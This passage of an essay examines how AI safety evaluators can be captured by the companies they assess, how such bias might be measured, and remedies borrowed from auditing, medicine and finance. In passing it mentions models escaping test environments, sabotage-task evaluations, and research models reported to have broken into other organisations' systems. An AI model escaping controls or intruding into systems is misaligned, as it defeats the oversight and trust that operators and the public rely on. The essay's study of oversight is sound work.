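Later events provide a standard that doesn't depend on another judge's opinions. Evaluators can state the probability that a specific thing will happen by a specific date, such as a company reporting within six months that one of its models escaped a test environment. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

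Capture should push forecast errors in one direction, but the Brier score measures accuracy and doesn't show that direction. An observer can check for it by comparing the forecasts with how often the events occurred. If an evaluator gave 50 unwelcome events a 10 per cent chance each, about five should happen. If the forecasts were sound and the events independent, the chance of 12 or more happening would be only about three in a thousand.

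Medicine has a similar check when a disease leaves lasting evidence. Mizell, Morris and Carter (2009), in *Antemortem diagnosis of asbestosis by screening chest radiograph*, compared X-ray diagnoses with pathologists' findings in 273 autopsies. They wrote that no earlier study had made this comparison, although the diagnosis can decide who wins a lawsuit.

Stock analysts often assess companies that pay their employers. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that, among companies that had recently gone public, shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had handled the offering did worse afterwards than shares recommended by other analysts. *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that analysts with these ties gave more favourable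 recommendations and growth forecasts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. Investors can soon check an earnings forecast against the company's accounts, whereas a recommendation to buy is harder to prove wrong. An AI evaluator could similarly be lenient only where outsiders can't check its assessments.

Forecasts can't directly settle the most important disagreements. If each model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, an observer would need about 300 such models to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Researchers therefore have to test forecasts on lesser events, and an evaluator who predicts those well may still be wrong about catastrophes. A good warning can also look false, because the predicted incident never happens if the company fixes the problem.

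### Tracking a threshold over time

An evaluator can also set a standard before seeing the results and let others check whether it changes. Suppose an evaluator writes in January that a model completing half of a set of sabotage tasks would pose a significant risk. In June a model completes 55 per cent, and the evaluator calls the risk moderate. The evaluator may have a good reason for changing the standard, but now has to explain it.

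This measure compares people's judgements with their own earlier ones, so it can reveal a shift even if everyone in the field has shifted together. It misses any bias they already had in January.

Medical researchers have found a good deal of drift by this method. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 clinical trials in five leading journals against the outcomes that the researchers had said in advance they would measure, and found problems serious enough for a letter of correction in 58. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American heart disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. A significant benefit was reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers were first required to register outcomes in advance, but in only two of the 25 published later. The drop fits the suspicion that researchers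 had previously chosen the outcomes that looked best, though better ordinary care may have left new treatments less room to help.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports a review which found that the leading companies had backed away from some safety protocols. An evaluator or trustee who approves each loosening in turn has let the company move their standard too, but the companies' changes alone don't show that this has happened. An observer could list every change to a company's thresholds, mark whether it loosened or tightened them, and record how each overseer responded.

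Some revisions are justified, because early thresholds were often guesses and new models can make a test too easy to be useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. A company's grades can be compared over time only if the graders haven't changed their own standards. An overseer who expects to be tracked can set a threshold so high or so vague that no model will clearly cross it.

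### Dissent, borrowed wording and maps of ties

If each member of a five-person panel independently disagrees with the company a fifth of the time, all five will side with it on about a third of the questions. The chance of ten unanimous verdicts for the company in a row would be roughly 1 in 70,000. A record like that suggests that the members are following each other or their chair, or that the cases were clear. It indicates capture only if the members who give way usually do so in the company's favour.

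People may also disagree less when outsiders can see them. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after they learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read full transcripts of their meetings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. That would produce useful data, but evaluators could still settle their differences before writing anything down, or a panel could appoint one reliable critic whom the others always outvote.

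Shared wording is easier to trace. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today and two partner organisations, used software to compare American state bills with model bills written by interest groups. It found more than 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. A match can show where a bill's wording came from, but the legislator may have copied it because they agreed with it. Two texts can also match because both borrowed from a third, or because a company copied its regulator's language. Anyone can now remove the evidence by having a language model paraphrase the text.

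Another method measures changes in substance rather than wording. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which Tran and colleagues cite, Yackee and Yackee examined whether American agencies changed proposed rules in the direction public comments had asked for. Researchers could similarly compare an evaluator's drafts from before and after the company commented on them, and count the changes that made the conclusions milder. The count would have to exclude corrections of real errors.

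Maps of funding and careers measure exposure to influence, not its effects. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces evaluations to their funders and finds that the same few charities, companies and governments appear repeatedly, and that the money is more concentrated than it would be if allocated at random. But few donors have ever taken an interest in testing advanced AI, so we would expect the money to be concentrated even if no donor had any influence.

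A map shows only the ties that people disclose. OpenMined, which made the software for the Google pilot, thanks Coefficient Giving for years of funding and Google, Microsoft and Meta for early support. On a map it would appear closely tied to the company whose model it helped to test, although the funding doesn't alter how the cryptography works. An organisation that disclosed less, or whose donors gave through intermediaries, would show fewer ties. Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which would also be missing from the map.

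The other measures still require maps. In the simple model, someone must identify which judges have a tie, and a reviewer whose ties are unknown may end up in the wrong group.

### Why redaction prevents most of these tests

The true risk cancels out of the difference between the two scores only if both judges see the same evidence. When a company redacts the outsider's copy of a report, the difference becomes b plus the effect of the redactions.

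If an embedded evaluator scores a model's risk at 30 and an outside reviewer, working from the redacted report, scores it at 45, the evaluator may be 15 points too lenient, or the redacted material may justify the lower score. Redaction can also hide a bias completely. Suppose the full evidence supports a score of 50, the evaluator leans 10 points towards the company, and the company has redacted material that would have raised any reader's score by 10 points. The evaluator and the reviewer would both give a score of 40, so comparing their scores would not reveal the bias.

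More reports don't solve this, because redactions are systematic and don't average out. A company is most likely to remove details about its newest methods, which may also be the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted details of this kind from the study of its research speed, so an outside reviewer could not properly repeat METR's judgement.

Name-swap tests can still use invented cases, but not the real confidential files. Anyone tracking a threshold needs the test results that supposedly crossed it. Scoring forecasts requires a reliable record of what happened, which the companies often hold too. If they underreport incidents, a lenient forecaster will look well calibrated. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside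 those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

Cotra argues for publishing more evidence partly because outsiders could then evaluate the evaluators. She writes that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is "about as good as mine". Even that report left out the prompts and code METR used in its analysis.

When evidence can't leave a company, a second team could still read it there. The company could give them the same files, interview notes and access as the first team, without telling them the first team's conclusions. The members would know which company they were judging, but they could come from outside the usual circle of evaluators and leave before they made friends there. If their judgements were as noisy as those in the earlier example, 11 double readings would usually be enough to detect a 6-point bias. By September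 2026, Charnock and colleagues could list only two embedded assessments of any kind, one of which had lasted six days.

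## Rules that do not rely on self-assessment

AI evaluators have published too few verdicts for most tests of bias, and collecting enough could take years. A ban on gifts doesn't depend on such tests, because the people who enforce it don't need to know whether a gift changed anyone's mind. Other rules require people to disclose their ties, limit how long they hold a role, or stop companies from choosing their own overseers. Researchers have studied several of these rules in other fields, and some worked much better than others.

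### Disclosure

Disclosure is easy, and METR already practises it, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can make advice worse. Some participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it up close. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

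Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below the suggestion on average, compared with about $3 for those who didn't know. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the informed guesses were still about $1 higher.

Advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or may feel that disclosing the conflict entitles them to act on it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both mechanisms in further experiments. An evaluator who sincerely thinks a model is safe has no motive to exaggerate deliberately, so the jar experiment probably overstates that danger for cognitive capture. But the evaluator could still become less careful after disclosing a conflict, because it feels already dealt with.

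Other experiments found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing was lying on purpose. Readers of an AI safety report get no such clue. When METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, readers can't tell how much, if at all, to discount its conclusions.

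Sah's later research suggests that the effect of disclosure on advisers depends on their profession's norms. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) reports a talk in which Sah said that disclosure increased bias in a financial setting, where many people assume that advisers put themselves first, but reduced it in a medical setting, where the norm is to put patients first. AI evaluators generally see themselves as serving the public, so disclosure may well make them more careful.

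Sah thinks disclosure works best when it persuades people to give up a tie so that they have nothing to disclose. An evaluator can sell shares or end job talks, but can't give up access to the company and still do the work.

The Sunshine Act applied payment disclosure to the whole medical profession. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) reports that the share of doctors receiving payments fell in every specialty between 2014 and 2018, but the total value of payments held steady outside primary care. Annual payments fell for doctors who received less than $50,000 and held steady or rose for those who received more. Publicity seems to have discouraged small gifts more than large contracts. But the Act covered the whole country at once, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. Lexchin found no evidence that the disclosure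 database changed what doctors prescribe.

Doctors' disclosures are also unreliable. Of 270 American doctors who helped write treatment guidelines published in 2020, 101 declared no financial conflict although companies had paid them. Researchers can catch such omissions because the companies have to report their payments. AI companies could also publish what they give evaluators, including free tokens and job offers, so that readers don't have to rely on the evaluators' disclosures.

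### Limits on contact

Nineteen American academic medical centres restricted visits by drug-company representatives between 2006 and 2012. Ian Larkin and colleagues compared the prescriptions of 2,126 doctors at these centres with those of similar doctors elsewhere, according to NIH, the US government's medical research agency. Their 2017 paper found that the promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3 per cent, a relative fall of about 9 per cent.

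Psychiatric News (2017) reports that prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres with stricter policies, which limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the buildings and included ways to enforce the rules. Only one of the other eight centres saw a significant change. The centres chose their own policies, so doctors at some of the strict ones may already have been losing patience with sales talk. But the study followed prescribing before and after each policy, which makes it more convincing than a comparison between strict and lenient hospitals.

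State laws provide similar evidence. Lexchin describes a study by King and Bearman of 189 million prescriptions for psychiatric drugs from 2005 to 2009. In states that banned gifts, the market shares of costly new drugs were 39 to 83 per cent lower, and disclosure laws had a significantly smaller effect. These reductions are much larger than those at the medical centres, so the states probably differed in other ways too. Still, this is the most direct comparison of gift bans and disclosure laws, and it favours bans.

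Restrictions may not change what people do once they leave the institution. A Canadian survey that Lexchin cites compared doctors who had trained under a policy limiting companies' access to them with doctors who had trained before it or at another university. Those who had trained under the policy were as likely as the others to have met sales representatives in their offices in the past year, but less likely to find the representatives' information useful. The survey didn't measure prescribing, but two other studies did, and both found that doctors who had trained under restrictions later prescribed less of most of the heavily promoted or newly marketed psychiatric drugs studied.

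An embedded evaluator can't avoid all contact, because the engineers know things that aren't written down. A company could give evaluators a separate office and let them interview staff by appointment, without shared lunches or parties. That might prevent some friendships, but evaluators would miss what people mention casually. In an editorial on Larkin's study, Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley similarly warned that restricting drug representatives' access to doctors carries risks if nothing replaces the education about new drugs that companies provide. One Oregon clinic that stopped seeing representatives started its own monthly staff lunch and found sources of information outside the industry.

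### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence for any of these rules comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

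The scheme already allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it barred audit firms from working for the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors had still filed false reports despite both rules.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new arrangement, which ran for two years. It made four changes:

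- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

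Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old arrangement. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported only 7 per cent of factories as over the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59 per cent over it. Auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
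| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported more pollution at factories they were assigned to than at factories that hired them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the new arrangement.

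About six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories in the new scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few factories under the old arrangement had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimated reduction. The dirtiest factories had the most to lose from honest audits because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. Adverse findings about AI models rarely lead to penalties that severe.

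### What the Gujarat trial cannot separate

Every factory in the new scheme got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks, or whether any of them would work alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take bribes on top of the higher fee, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

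The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old arrangement. Because the bonus started for everyone in the scheme at once, some other change at the same time might have caused the rise, but it is hard to explain without the bonus.

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. Italy stopped letting towns choose their own financial auditors and began assigning them at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that this broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and that affected towns improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was larger where the risk of capture had been highest. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that independence helps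 less when the auditor doesn't understand the accounts.

Gujarat's auditors mostly lied, and they presumably knew it, so the trial is strong evidence that changing the incentives can reduce corruption, and weaker evidence about overseers who believe what they write. Assigning auditors should help with sincere bias too, since an auditor with no client to please has less reason to favor the client's view. The back-checks are harder to copy, because two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but no instrument measures an AI model's risk. A bonus for matching the second team's opinion might reward agreement rather than accuracy.

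### A common fund for AI evaluation

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to Gujarat's central pool. Leading AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

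The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves, so the trial didn't test whether companies will pay for auditors they can't choose. Participants at the workshop where Sah spoke heard that two institutions had tried to pool industry money for medical research, but the companies had withdrawn it, presumably because they could no longer gain influence or recognition. Another hospital did set up a pool, but it then told doctors who had funded them and required them to write thank-you notes. A voluntary AI fund would have the same weakness, and a compulsory levy would be safer because a company that disliked an assessment couldn't reduce its next contribution.

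A fund would make less difference to METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. A company that can turn away the evaluator a fund sends is still choosing its evaluator. For METR, the equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment would be a law that lets a third party decide which evaluator each company must admit. That third party would become a target for lobbying and need rules of its own.

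Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of funding, including insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk. They don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence, but in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluation organisations, so the proposed rules would apply to their own employers.

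Brundage and colleagues suggest that no auditor should depend heavily on a single client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm that audits only five AI companies must get at least 20 per cent of its fees from one of them, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take on clients outside the small group of leading developers.

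### Rotation, cooling-off and recusal

Koivula and Tlaie propose moving assessors to another company after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the next client also chooses its auditor, because a firm's reputation for leniency follows it. Rotation might do more against capture through friendship, but the right interval is unclear. One supervisor told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks, but an evaluator who left an AI company that quickly would barely have learned how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

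Staggered terms would reduce the loss of knowledge. If a company hosted six evaluators and the two longest-serving were replaced every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience. The newcomers might still pick up the outlook of those four.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and its overseer. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. It should weaken old loyalties in people who arrive from a company and make a company job less tempting to people who might leave for one. The research on bank regulators and SEC lawyers gives only mixed support for this. A long wait would also put off good candidates who hope to return to building AI systems. A ban on job talks during an assessment is much less of a burden, and it would have covered the METR evaluator who was negotiating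 with Anthropic.

Where a long waiting period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This exception reflects the shortage of experts, since former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares quickly. An expert with a large shareholding could still strongly influence the lead auditor.

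Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular decision, relies on self-assessment if the person with the potential conflict decides when to do it. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict. The legal team then recommends what to do, consulting the staff member where appropriate. It may suggest telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. Coefficient Giving also promises that nobody will suffer for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can count against an employee's performance.

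Staff still have to decide who counts as a close friend, but that is easier than telling whether the friendship has affected their judgement. The policy also takes into account whether another suitable reviewer is available. AI evaluation is a small field, so there often won't be one, and exceptions made for a shortage of reviewers would be more common there than in larger fields.

### Rival teams with the same evidence

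Two evaluation teams could work through the same evidence and publish separate conclusions. Each team would know that the other might expose a lenient reading, even if nobody counted their disagreements. In 2005 the medical journal JAMA introduced a similar rule, which required an independent statistician to analyse the data separately if a paper's sponsor had helped analyse it. The cardiologist Rita Redberg told the National Academies workshop that someone should check whether the rule had made papers more objective.

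Competition between evaluators helps only if they don't want the same thing from the company. If Anthropic could invite back whichever of two teams it preferred, both would have a reason to please it, and the public might take their agreement with each other as confirmation. Someone other than Anthropic should therefore assign the teams their work, and each team should reach its conclusions before reading the other's. Rivalry could also make evaluators harsher than the evidence warrants, if they win attention by finding problems the other team missed.

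### What American states require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would therefore bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not from auditing OpenAI.

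The ban on financial interests can't cover the audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. Illinois has therefore kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A financial test also wouldn't catch friendships or dependence on future access. The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which might bring in accountants' stricter rules on personal ties, depending on how regulators and courts read that phrase.

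Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This leaves them less room for lenient judgement than deciding whether a model is safe would, but the company decides what the framework says. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, which the company publishes.

New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. So rules that protect evaluators from capture depend on legislators, whom companies also lobby.

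California took a different approach in September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes new laws that provide for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. A registry doesn't make auditors independent, but a state would need one before it could assign them at random.

### When independence costs knowledge

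Nearly every rule that removes ties to AI companies also removes people who know the subject. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading AI systems. Even advice on the new laws comes partly from people with such ties. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left Anthropic's trust for a senior job at the company, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its law on advanced AI.

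Whether the loss of knowledge is worth it depends on how many people judge each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders score a model's risk 6 points too low on average because of their ties, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. Outsiders have no bias, but they know less, so their random errors have a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the typical error of each group's average score, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

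| Judges in the group | Insiders | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

A single insider, though biased, does better than a single outsider. With four of each, the outsiders do better, because averaging reduces random errors but not the bias the insiders share. Averaging wouldn't help the outsiders either if they all misunderstood the same technical point. Finding four qualified outsiders for every model would also be difficult, and companies may tell them less than they tell people they trust.

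An alternative is to take advice from people with ties to the company but let only people without ties decide. For example, former OpenAI engineers could explain how the company trains its models, while nuclear inspectors and drug-safety statisticians decide whether the evidence is good enough. Drug advisory committees already work somewhat like this, but many of the physicians who speak to their voting members have financial ties to drug companies. The people deciding would therefore need time and money to question experts they choose themselves, including some who have fallen out with the company.
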